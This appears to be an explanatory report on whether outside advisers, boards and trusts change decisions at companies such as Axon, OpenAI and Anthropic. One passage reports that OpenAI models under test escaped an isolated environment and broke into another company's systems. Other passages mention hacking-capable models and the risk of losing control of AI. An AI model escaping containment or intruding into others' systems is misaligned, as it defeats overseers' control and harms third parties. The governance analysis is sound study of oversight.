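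Security failures at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant later suggested that the reforms had gone less well than the committee's progress reports had indicated. In 2020 an employee entered the central control room with a colleague's pass, and equipment for detecting intruders turned out to have been out of order. In April 2021 Japan's nuclear regulator barred TEPCO from moving fuel at the plant, which prevented a restart until the regulator lifted the ban in December 2023.

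## Can outside advisers win trust for an organisation that ignores them?

When TEPCO quoted its outside monitors in a press release, it presumably hoped readers would trust the company more. This effect is hard to test because an organisation that listens to outsiders may improve and so deserve the extra trust. The clearest evidence comes from companies that announced a reform and never carried it out.

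### Plans that nobody used

Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, studied long-term incentive plans, which make part of a chief executive's pay depend on meeting profit targets over three to six years. Large investors wanted managers' pay to follow results, while chief executives generally prefer less risky pay. The 408 American companies in the study announced 197 new plans between 1985 and 1991 and made no awards under 102 of them.

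They measured how far each company's share return exceeded the return expected from market movements, over the two days ending when the company mailed the announcement to shareholders.

| | Plan used | Plan never used |
|---|---|---|
| All announcements | +1.85% | +2.13% |
| Announcement stressed shareholders' interests | +2.15% | +2.83% |
| Announcement did not | +1.44% | +1.37% |

Investors rewarded unused plans about as much as plans that companies put into practice. They paid more attention to how a plan was explained than to whether it was used, although Westphal and Zajac's earlier research had found that plans with the more appealing explanation were no different from the rest. A careful reader might have suspected that a plan was unused, because companies that used their plans announced the first awards in the same mailing.

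A year or so later, the companies with unused plans were still 1.96% ahead, but this is weak evidence. A single share's return can differ from its expected return by 30 percentage points in a year, so an average over 102 companies could be off by about three points by chance. The two-day result is more convincing. However, Westphal and Zajac note that Gaver, Gaver and Battistel found no significant reaction to such plans in 1992, possibly because their sample included smaller companies.

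Unused plans also seem to have protected chief executives from stronger boards. In the three years after announcing one, a company had less than half the usual odds of separating the jobs of chief executive and board chair. If 5% of companies would normally have done so in a given year, only about 2% would have after announcing an unused plan. The ratio of outside to inside directors also grew more slowly, though that estimate was only just statistically significant. Westphal and Zajac argue that the plans satisfied shareholders, who then stopped pressing for other reforms. But they had previously found that unused plans were more common where the chief executive had more influence over the board, and such a chief executive could also have resisted these changes directly. They adjusted for several measures of the board's power, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

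Ward, Brown and Graffin (2009) also read the wider research as showing that both real and symbolic reforms can work as signals to investors. This is good evidence that an organisation can gain from a reform that exists only on paper. It is weaker evidence about outside advisers than about pay plans, because advisers can tell journalists that they are being ignored.

### Outsiders who already agree

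A company can reduce that risk by choosing outsiders who like it. Researchers rarely know what directors thought of a company before they joined its board, but stock analysts publish their opinions, and some later become directors of companies they covered. In *Hiring Cheerleaders*, Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy found that 82.0% of the recommendations by analysts who later joined the board were "buy" or "strong buy", compared with 56.9% of other analysts' recommendations. These directors still met the regulatory definition of independence.

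Optimistic analysts might be more willing to accept a board seat, or might have understood the company better than their rivals. The second explanation is less likely because the appointed analysts had performed worse than their peers. But former analysts are a small and unusual group of directors, and the comparison shows whom companies choose without showing whether the appointments mislead anyone. Investors may partly discount such appointments. In Nguyen and Nielsen's study of sudden deaths, the share price fell much less when the director who died owed the seat to the current chief executive.

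The public may care less about who makes a decision than about whether they agree with it. In a 2022 survey experiment, *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Christina Pan and colleagues showed American Facebook users decisions on whether posts should stay up, randomly attributing each decision to contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. People considered the expert panel more legitimate than the algorithm or the jury, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had supposedly made it.

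The experts in that experiment made the decisions, so it doesn't show what happens when a company ignores its advisers. Researchers could test this directly by telling one group only that a technology company has an outside board, telling a second that the company overruled its board, and telling a third nothing about a board. The difference in trust between the first and third groups would measure how much having a board legitimizes the company, and the difference between the first and second would measure how much trust the company could lose if the board's objections became public.

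### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on subjects such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. The council had no power over Google's decisions. Google planned four meetings that year and promised to publish a summary of the discussions.

More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, said he would not serve. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

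The council never gave any advice, so Google had nothing to follow or ignore. But the episode suggests that appointing a panel of prominent outsiders doesn't always make a company look better. Many of Google's employees took the choice of members as a sign of whose opinions the company valued, and they lost some trust in Google as a result. A company that wants legitimacy from a board has to choose people its audience respects, which limits how many friends it can appoint.

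### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, gave its advisers more power to scrutinise it. In 2016 it appointed a panel of unpaid reviewers, chaired by the former member of parliament Julian Huppert, to review its health business. That business was developing Streams, an app that alerts hospital staff to patients with signs of kidney injury. The reviewers published annual reports and had a budget, which they used to commission a security audit. They could therefore criticise the company in public without resigning, but they couldn't stop it from doing anything.

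The biggest official finding about the project came from Britain's data protection regulator, which ruled in July 2017 that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had broken the law when it gave DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients.

In their 2018 report, the reviewers asked how DeepMind's health business could keep its promises if Alphabet later told it to break them. That November, about five months later, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google, and the panel ended. DeepMind said a panel designed for a British business would probably not suit a global one. The reviewers had enough access to find a real weakness and were free to publish it, but the parent company could still reorganise the business and leave them with nothing to review.

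### Axon's ethics board

The best-documented case is Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras. It formed an ethics board in 2018, which by 2022 had twelve members, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. The board published reports, but its role was only advisory. According to its former chair, Barry Friedman, its operating principles required Axon to consult it before announcing a weapon-carrying drone.

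Nine members later described their achievements in the *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022). Friedman founded the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school. The table combines the members' account with later events.

| Subject | What the board wanted | What Axon did |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition on body cameras | No face-matching products | Agreed in 2019; joined a police trial in 2025 |
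| Tool for collecting social media data | Members count its withdrawal as a sign of their influence | Withdrew it |
| Licence plate readers | Laws to control their use | Promoted such laws |
| Whom the company serves | The community, not the police, as the ultimate customer | Created a community coalition, then replaced it in 2022 |
| Taser-equipped drones | No pilot study | Announced a much larger plan, then paused it |

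The members also said that Axon had rejected their advice on some earlier occasions, without saying which. They wrote the list of successes themselves, and people who give up their time to sit on a board have a motive to believe their work mattered. But most of the members had just resigned in anger, so they had little reason to flatter the company.

Face recognition is the best-documented case. The Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board* says that, after a year of meetings and research, the board found the technology too unreliable for body cameras and unequal in how well it worked across races and genders. Axon agreed not to develop face-matching products. The full report (Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board, 2019) also discusses how the board worked, including the free exchange of information and the importance of avoiding unnecessary limits on its scope.

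In a carefully worded statement quoted in Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said the company would not sell face matching on its cameras "at this time". He also mentioned technical limitations, so Axon might have waited for a while anyway.

The delay ended in December 2025, when police in the Canadian city of Edmonton began testing Axon cameras with face recognition. Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) called it a limited trial. Daily Excelsior's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* reported that Smith described it as early-stage field research, not a product launch. Friedman objected that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting. The board probably helped delay the technology for more than six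 years, including three after most of its members had left, which counts as changing a decision even though the board could not make the delay permanent.

### Nine resignations

The board spent more than a year on Axon's proposal for a small pilot study in which police would use a Taser-equipped drone only where it might let them avoid firing a gun. In spring 2022 it voted 8–4 against the pilot. Members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also worked out what controls a responsible pilot would need and began writing a public report.

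On 2 June, nine days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced a different plan. Axon would develop Taser drones for installation in schools and other public places, alongside surveillance cameras that streamed in real time. The board had never considered drones as an answer to mass shootings. Friedman told the news site The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board (*Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023).

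Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June. Only eight had voted against the pilot, so at least one of those who resigned had been willing to see a limited trial. That member must have objected to the new plan or to how Axon announced it, not to every use of an armed drone.

Axon paused the project the same day. Smith said the announcement had been meant to start a conversation, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. The timing suggests that the resignations mattered, but public anger may have contributed too. EFF (2022), a digital rights group, thanked both the board and people who had protested on social media. One of the nine, Jennifer Lynch, worked for EFF, so the group had no obvious reason to play down the board's part. Axon also gave up no sales by pausing, because the drone was still an early concept.

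The change of direction did not last. In April 2023 Axon said it saw opportunities to explore robots with "less-lethal" equipment in the longer term. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. A spokesperson told The Markup in September that Axon was still exploring the Taser drone in its research programme. Axon had not shipped one to any customer.

### OpenAI's well-being council

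OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, introduced a council of outside experts on 14 October 2025 to advise it on how AI affects mental health. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says the members will ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, but that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make". The listed members are mainly researchers in psychology, child development and digital health.

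The same page gives an example of influence from before the council formally existed. OpenAI says it had consulted individual members about parental controls, including which to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. It says their feedback shaped the tone of the messages. Nothing in the company's account suggests that the experts asked for anything OpenAI was reluctant to do.

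OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults a few hours after the company introduced the council. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the post surprised OpenAI's staff. That makes it less likely that the company planned the council as cover for the announcement, but it evidently didn't wait for the council's opinion.

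OpenAI briefed the council on its planned "adult mode" in January 2026, and the members unanimously objected, though the company had already told them it intended to go ahead. They argued that AI erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that children would get around the age checks. One member warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT.

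The worry about children was plausible. OpenAI's age-detection system had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults, according to The Decoder. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of the roughly 100 million users under 18 each week.

OpenAI postponed adult mode in early March but insisted that it would still come, then shelved it indefinitely later that month. In September it still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The company has so far done what the council wanted, but it is much less clear whether it did so because of the council.

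Most of the reports give more weight to people other than the advisers. An AFP story, *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), mentions opposition from staff and investors but does not mention the council. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* says criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were reportedly decisive. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) includes the advisers but suggests the investors may have mattered most, because some of them saw little profit in the product and a serious risk to OpenAI's reputation. Engineers also found that models trained on sexual material produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out.

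The strongest sign of the council's influence is the reason OpenAI gave, which closely matches the members' first objection. OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. But it is also easier for a company to cite a need for research in public than to cite investors' objections.

The advisers may have helped indirectly. The Journal reported their warning between the March delay and the final decision, when at least eight lawsuits already accused ChatGPT of contributing to users' deaths. Investors worried about OpenAI's reputation now knew that its own experts had predicted more harm of this kind, and so would any court that later heard a claim about adult mode. This required someone to tell a reporter about the warning, but it didn't require anyone on the council to resign.

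### What a threat to leave is worth

An adviser who has failed to persuade a company, and has no vote, can still make it expensive to refuse. Suppose that following the advice would cost the company C, and that a public departure would cost it L in lost customers, recruits and goodwill. If the company thinks the advisers will leave with probability q, it should follow the advice whenever

C < qL

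L is roughly the legitimacy the advisers brought, so the threat is worthless if they brought none. The formula also explains why a company might prefer sympathetic outsiders like the analysts in *Hiring Cheerleaders*. They may bring almost as much legitimacy as critics would, but the company can expect a much lower q.

The next table uses invented figures. Following the advice would cost $10 million in every row.

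| Situation | Damage from a departure, L | How likely departure must be before the company gives in |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers leave and explain why | $40 million | More than 25% |
| Confidentiality rules hide the reason | $20 million | More than 50% |
| The reason is hidden and the company quickly finds respected replacements | $10 million | It never gives in |

Confidentiality can also hurt the company. Outsiders who know that board members cannot speak may discount the board's approval, so a company that silences its advisers completely could lose much of the legitimacy it wanted from them. Axon's members were able to publish the 8–4 vote, the earlier successes and the broken promise to consult, which gave reporters a detailed story within days. The OpenAI council's objection, by contrast, stayed out of the news for weeks.

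A threat to resign works only until somebody carries it out, because the company has then already suffered the damage and can do as it likes. Axon still had a reason to pause after the members left, since pausing might win back some goodwill, but it resumed exploring the idea once attention had faded. The threat failed in the way that mattered most to the board, since Smith made his announcement despite Friedman's plea. He may not have expected nine people to leave, or may have thought the plan was worth losing them.

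Advisers therefore have to decide which defeat justifies resigning. Axon's advisers stayed after earlier rejections and kept what they called an "unparalleled view" of products that police suppliers were only thinking about. When they left, they lost that view and could no longer comment on the company's unpublished plans. They could still criticise Axon publicly, and in January 2023 they released a report recommending safety thresholds, approval by local lawmakers and a ban on drones that use force without a human decision.

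Resignations over a disagreement usually remove more critics than supporters, so the members who remain may be easier to please. If all eight opponents of the drone pilot were among the nine who resigned, a board that had opposed the pilot by two to one was left with three members who had all voted for it. The statement doesn't show how each person voted, so the real change may have been smaller.

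Rather than rely on those three, Axon unveiled a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council in September 2022 to advise on a limited number of products each year. Axon calls the council independent, but an Axon executive vice president leads it. A year later, The Markup could find no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles, and Axon declined to make members available for interviews. The old board's reports also seemed to have disappeared from Axon's website.

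One shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, was not reassured. It asked other investors to vote to end the drone programme and complained that Smith still had not committed to following the new council's advice. Members of that council could resign too, but few people outside Axon would know what they had been asked to approve.

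## Have outsiders at OpenAI and Anthropic changed decisions?

Axon's and Google's advisers could only make recommendations, but some outsiders at OpenAI and Anthropic have the formal power to dismiss a chief executive, hold back a new model or choose directors. Neither company publishes how its outsiders vote, so the evidence on how they use these powers comes mainly from one public crisis, testimony in a lawsuit and company documents.

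### Five days in November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the business that made ChatGPT. Three of its six members were executives: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were outsiders: technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, AI policy researcher Helen Toner, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Outsiders had held six of nine seats at the start of the year, but three of them had left.

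On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The three outsiders and Sutskever voted to remove him. The outsiders' votes were decisive, since Sutskever could not have removed Altman without them.

The dismissal lasted five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. On 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement to bring him back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and D'Angelo kept his.

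A threat to leave works the same way whether it comes from employees or advisers. In this case, the damage from a departure, L, was close to the value of the whole company. The probability of a departure, q, was high because Microsoft had offered jobs to people who left. The outsiders had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not run OpenAI without its staff.

The directors told employees very little about what Altman had done, and a better explanation might have won more support. But even a full account might have failed, because a planned sale of employees' shares depended on the company surviving. The directors also lacked information themselves. Toner later said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

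The outsiders won some concessions. Altman returned without a board seat, which he regained the following March, and accepted an outside investigation. The law firm that investigated concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that his conduct had not required his removal. The outsiders briefly changed the terms on which Altman ran OpenAI but did not permanently replace him. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, writes that the divisions behind the dismissal also made more people aware of worries that OpenAI was straying from its mission.

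### A committee that can hold back a model

OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in 2024 with Altman as a member. That September it became an independent board committee without him. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) names four members: Zico Kolter, the committee's chair and head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; D'Angelo; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a model's release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns.

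OpenAI had given the committee this power and could have taken it away, as the operator of Davis-Besse could have with its restart panel. Taking it away became harder in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI. Kolter told O'Brien that these largely confirmed the authority his committee already had. The main gain was therefore that OpenAI could no longer abolish the committee's powers without breaking its agreements with two state governments.

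The best public assessment of the commitments comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the reorganisation. It has an obvious point of view, but it also records where OpenAI has complied. The table lists the terms that most affect outsiders' influence, plus one later appointment.

| Commitment | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | The rule is in the company's charter; how directors apply it is private |
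| The committee oversees safety and can require safeguards, including halting a release | Kolter has testified that it asked for delays |
| The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board and may observe the company's board meetings | Kolter holds the post |
| Within a year, at least one more director sits only on the nonprofit's board | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 |
| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs | No staff are publicly known to work on oversight |
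| The company reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | It had published no report by September 2026; the first was due soon afterwards |

The agreements also give the committee a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. But OpenAI has published neither the contract nor its definition of "safety and security". A launch presumably needs the committee's approval, but it is less clear whether a risky experiment or a military contract does.

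According to *Not For Private Gain*, the nonprofit also has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, though others can dismiss them too. The overlap between the two boards weakens this check. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, reports that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be deciding whether to replace themselves.

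Most of these directors are outsiders in the sense that OpenAI does not employ them, and Altman is the only executive. Not For Private Gain found, however, that six of the ten directors in place before Christiano joined, including Altman, had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo's company, for example, is a major customer. OpenAI's agreements let the company's board decide which ties matter, whereas the draft European rules for banks list them.

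Directors who sit on both boards can hear about competitors' launches and revenue targets at one meeting and remember them when they vote on safety at the next, even though they are required to ignore profit in safety decisions. If they obeyed that rule, they would have the same duty on both boards and the overlap might not matter for those decisions, but nobody outside can check what they were thinking about when they voted.

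### Two requests for delay

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. He had to answer under oath in May 2026, when he testified at the trial of a lawsuit that Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, had brought over its move away from its nonprofit origins.

In the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models many other times by asking for information or more data before its final review. He reported no pushback when the committee used its authority.

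Kolter's testimony is the strongest evidence that outsiders at an AI company have changed decisions about its models. Delaying a release changes a decision, and the delay may have given staff time to fix something. Kolter chairs the committee, so he had reason to present its work favourably, and his testimony helped OpenAI's defence. But he testified under oath, and his claim is specific enough that documents or other witnesses could contradict it if it were false.

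How much the two requests changed depends on what management would have done without them. If OpenAI had an even chance of postponing each model anyway, the committee caused one of the two delays on average. Managers reportedly didn't push back, but that may be because the committee had the power to insist, or because they already had doubts about the models, as insiders did about some of the proposals that Korean boards rejected. Kolter's quoted answers don't identify the models or give the reasons for the delays or their length, so each delay could have been a two-day wait for a missing test or a two-month redesign.

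The informal delays may reveal more about the influence of OpenAI's committee than the formal ones do. A question from the committee can hold up a launch until it is answered, so managers who want to release on schedule have a reason to run the tests the committee is likely to ask about before it asks. If they do, the committee's influence will lead to better preparation and fewer delays, and someone counting only delays would wrongly conclude that the committee had become weaker.

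### What reaches the committee

The committee can question only what it knows about. OpenAI said in 2024 that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations and that members would regularly meet representatives of the safety and security teams. Kolter can also attend the company's board meetings and see the information its directors get on safety decisions. These rights are valuable, but none clearly lets the committee look for information on its own, and management still decides what goes into a briefing and which problems reach the board.

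The members also have other jobs. Kolter runs a university department and D'Angelo runs a company. In 2025, Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small AI policy group, told O'Brien he was cautiously optimistic about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. He warned that the commitments could "just be the words on paper", but thought it was too early to know. Ten months later, the Not For Private Gain report, which Calvin co-wrote, found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, though it had hired people to give away money.

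At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the OpenAI nonprofit and the company, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and the company the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so he may not have meant to describe its oversight role. A committee that relies entirely on safety research by the people who build the models would find it hard to discover that they had missed something, even though it makes sense for them to do most of that research.

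The committee's biggest test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into another company's systems. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had any part in the decisions that led up to the incident, or whether anyone had told it about earlier failures to contain the models. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation.

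Those decisions concerned how to test and supervise models before release. Kolter's testimony concerned the final review before a release, which is too late to prevent an accident during testing. The committee's remit also covers the development of models, so it could have asked about test environments earlier, and it may have. But the committee routinely reviews launches, whereas it hears about an engineer's decision to restart a test after a security problem only if someone thinks to report it. Australia's old central bank board had a similar gap.

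OpenAI's rules for dangerous models are another indication of how closely the committee was watching. In 2024 the company said the committee would approve the framework that sets criteria for launches. The current version, the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, calls for a review for possible updates at least once a year. OpenAI also intended to add safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain points out that by September 2026 OpenAI had rated a new model, Astra, as critical for its hacking abilities without having updated the framework.

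OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the framework, and it slowed some of its training in the meantime. The committee may have pushed for both steps. It may also have reviewed the framework on time and decided it needed no changes. But an outside committee clearly responsible for approving the rules could have asked for the missing safeguards well before the company needed them. If it did ask, it did not get them in time.

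The committee has also said little in public. *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧*, a September 2026 article from the Chinese technology outlet CNMO科技, reported that Kolter had not commented on the recent incidents and that his committee had the final say on releases, including Astra's the week before. If so, the committee approved a model with critical hacking abilities within weeks of the July disclosure. That could have been reasonable if it had first insisted on strong protections. Without a published explanation, or a leak like the one from OpenAI's separate well-being council, the public can't tell whether the approval was careful or routine.

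### A critic joins, and three employees leave

On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. He had helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback while working at OpenAI, and left in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center, which studies whether AI models could threaten the people who build them. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he warned that a rapid acceleration in AI could lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. He put the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, stressing that these were rough personal estimates.

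Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He said he was encouraged by how seriously the other committee members took these issues, and that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised the company's safety practices. He asked the public to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

His appointment, about six weeks before the deadline, fulfilled OpenAI's promise to add a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that it was a public relations move, because it followed weeks of criticism over the July incident. Even if so, that motive could give him influence. OpenAI would be embarrassed if a well-known safety researcher resigned and explained why, so his threat to leave has a high L. The company can also expect a fairly high q, because he has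 already said publicly that it is not doing enough. In both respects he is unlike the friendly analysts whom American companies like to appoint as directors.

Christiano has one vote on the committee. If the four earlier members have all stayed, the committee now has five members, three of whom also sit on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano would need to persuade one of those three to win a majority. Christiano's arguments may therefore matter more than his vote, especially since he adds to the committee's technical knowledge of how models might deceive their makers. No public evidence yet shows that he has changed a decision.

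Within a month of his appointment, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the July incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a research organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed an open letter to the committee and two other advisory groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking to the press and said they had tried to follow the company's rules, some of which were still taking shape during the investigation. They warned that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

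OpenAI gives a different account. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes its statement that the dismissed researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident. Korbak says OpenAI told him in person that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company defended the firings by citing a "breach of trust". OpenAI has not published enough detail for an outsider to decide between the accounts.

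The dispute matters for the committee whichever side is right. OpenAI had said the committee would oversee the investigation, and management then dismissed two people who had worked on it. It has not been publicly established whether the committee could question the dismissals beforehand or only learned of them afterwards. A chance to question them would have given the committee some control over its sources of information. Without one, management could remove the people most able to tell the committee what had gone wrong. Employees who are unsure which conversations could get them fired may also become more careful around committee members, even if OpenAI had good grounds in these three cases.

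The three employees' worst fear, that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, did not come true. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, METR was one of four organisations that began assessments inside the company in November. However, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Huo, 2026) reports that the pilot looked much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Altman made that promise before the dismissals, so the programme isn't evidence that the letter or the committee changed his mind.

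### A trust that chooses directors

Christiano had earlier been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust can choose Anthropic's directors and OpenAI's committee can delay a model, but neither body can do both.

Anthropic designed the Trust as a body of five people with no financial interest in the company. It holds a special class of shares, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. The number was to rise with time and fundraising until the Trust elected a majority, a point it reached in 2026. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so management no longer controls who joins.

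Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined Anthropic's trust in July 2026. Anthropic (2026) says that trustees are independent of its management and investors and hold no shares. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) describes an October appointment to what the headline calls "the trust that controls its board".

"Controls" may be too strong a word for the Trust's role. Anthropic wrote that it expected the board to make the consequential decisions and did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day matters or ordinary commercial strategy. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors, who would then have to instruct the executives. Some of the directors they elected might disagree.

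A trust that appoints a bare majority of a board may still need an ally among the other directors to win a disputed vote. Suppose a trust elects four of a board's seven members, and each of the four agrees with the trustees 80% of the time, independently of the others. If the other three directors all oppose the trustees, the trustees win only when all four of their appointees agree with them, which happens about 41% of the time. If one of the other three sides with the trustees, they need only three of their four appointees and win about 82% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real directors influence one another.

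The trustees can also remove the directors they elected. A director who repeatedly ignored them would risk losing the seat, so the Trust may influence votes without commenting on any particular decision. The studies of American nominating committees and of dissent on Chinese boards suggest that this influence could be strong. If directors are reluctant to upset the people who gave them their seats, oversight is better when those people are outsiders.

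But replacing a director takes time, and an AI company may decide within days whether to release a model or restart a test. The trustees might not learn of the problem until afterwards. The Trust has a right to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business, which would help it resist a merger more than a hurried launch. Its power to appoint directors is more useful for slower decisions, such as whether to keep a chief executive or how much to spend on safety.

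The trustees' expertise also affects what they might notice. Mowshowitz (2026), an independent writer on AI, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. An economist who led a central bank through a financial crisis may be excellent at choosing sensible directors and judging whether managers are hiding bad news, but he would be less likely than Christiano to see that a safety test was badly designed. The first kind of skill may be more useful for a body that mainly appoints people, provided some of its appointees have the second.

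### Who can overrule the trustees

Anthropic's original rules let a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company called the Trust an experiment and wanted to be able to fix mistakes. It raised the required majority as the Trust gained power.

In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares. Only Class A is for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

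| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company set up by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
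| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Because the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, investors can't outvote them, however many shares they buy. This protects the company's mission from shareholders who want faster profits, as long as the founders want to protect it, but it doesn't protect the trustees from the founders. The founders include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, who also chairs the board.

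According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He expects the founders to run Anthropic largely as they like for the foreseeable future, with the Trust taking over once enough of them have left. If he is right, the outsiders have the least power while the founders are still there.

This coalition of founders and staff closely resembles the one that defeated OpenAI's outside directors in 2023, but at Anthropic it could use a procedure instead of having to threaten to destroy the company. One argument for allowing this is that trustees can make mistakes, and a vote under known rules is less damaging than a mass resignation. Another is that Anthropic's employees may care more about safety than its investors do, so needing their support could restrain the founders. But outsiders are most valuable when everyone inside has convinced themselves that a dangerous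 plan is safe, and employees would then be likely to vote with the founders.

The share sale adds another pressure. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. OpenAI's rule is stricter on paper, since its directors must not consider profit in decisions about safety and security. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) says the filing gives Anthropic leeway on its mission and that going public will test its commitment.

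So far, the Trust's clearest effect is on who sits on the board. It is hard to find public evidence that Anthropic would have handled any release, safety rule or contract differently without the Trust, and there is nothing comparable to Kolter's testimony about specific delays. This only weakly suggests that the Trust has no influence, because a director it elected might have changed a plan in a private meeting, and managers might have dropped a plan they expected its directors to reject. The trustees have a regular chance to speak publicly, and Anthropic's (2026) report on its public benefit ends with a commentary from the Trust. It would be a stronger sign of independence if the trustees removed a director over a safety decision and explained why, and the founders let the removal stand.

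## How should an AI company's safety committee be built if outsiders are to matter?

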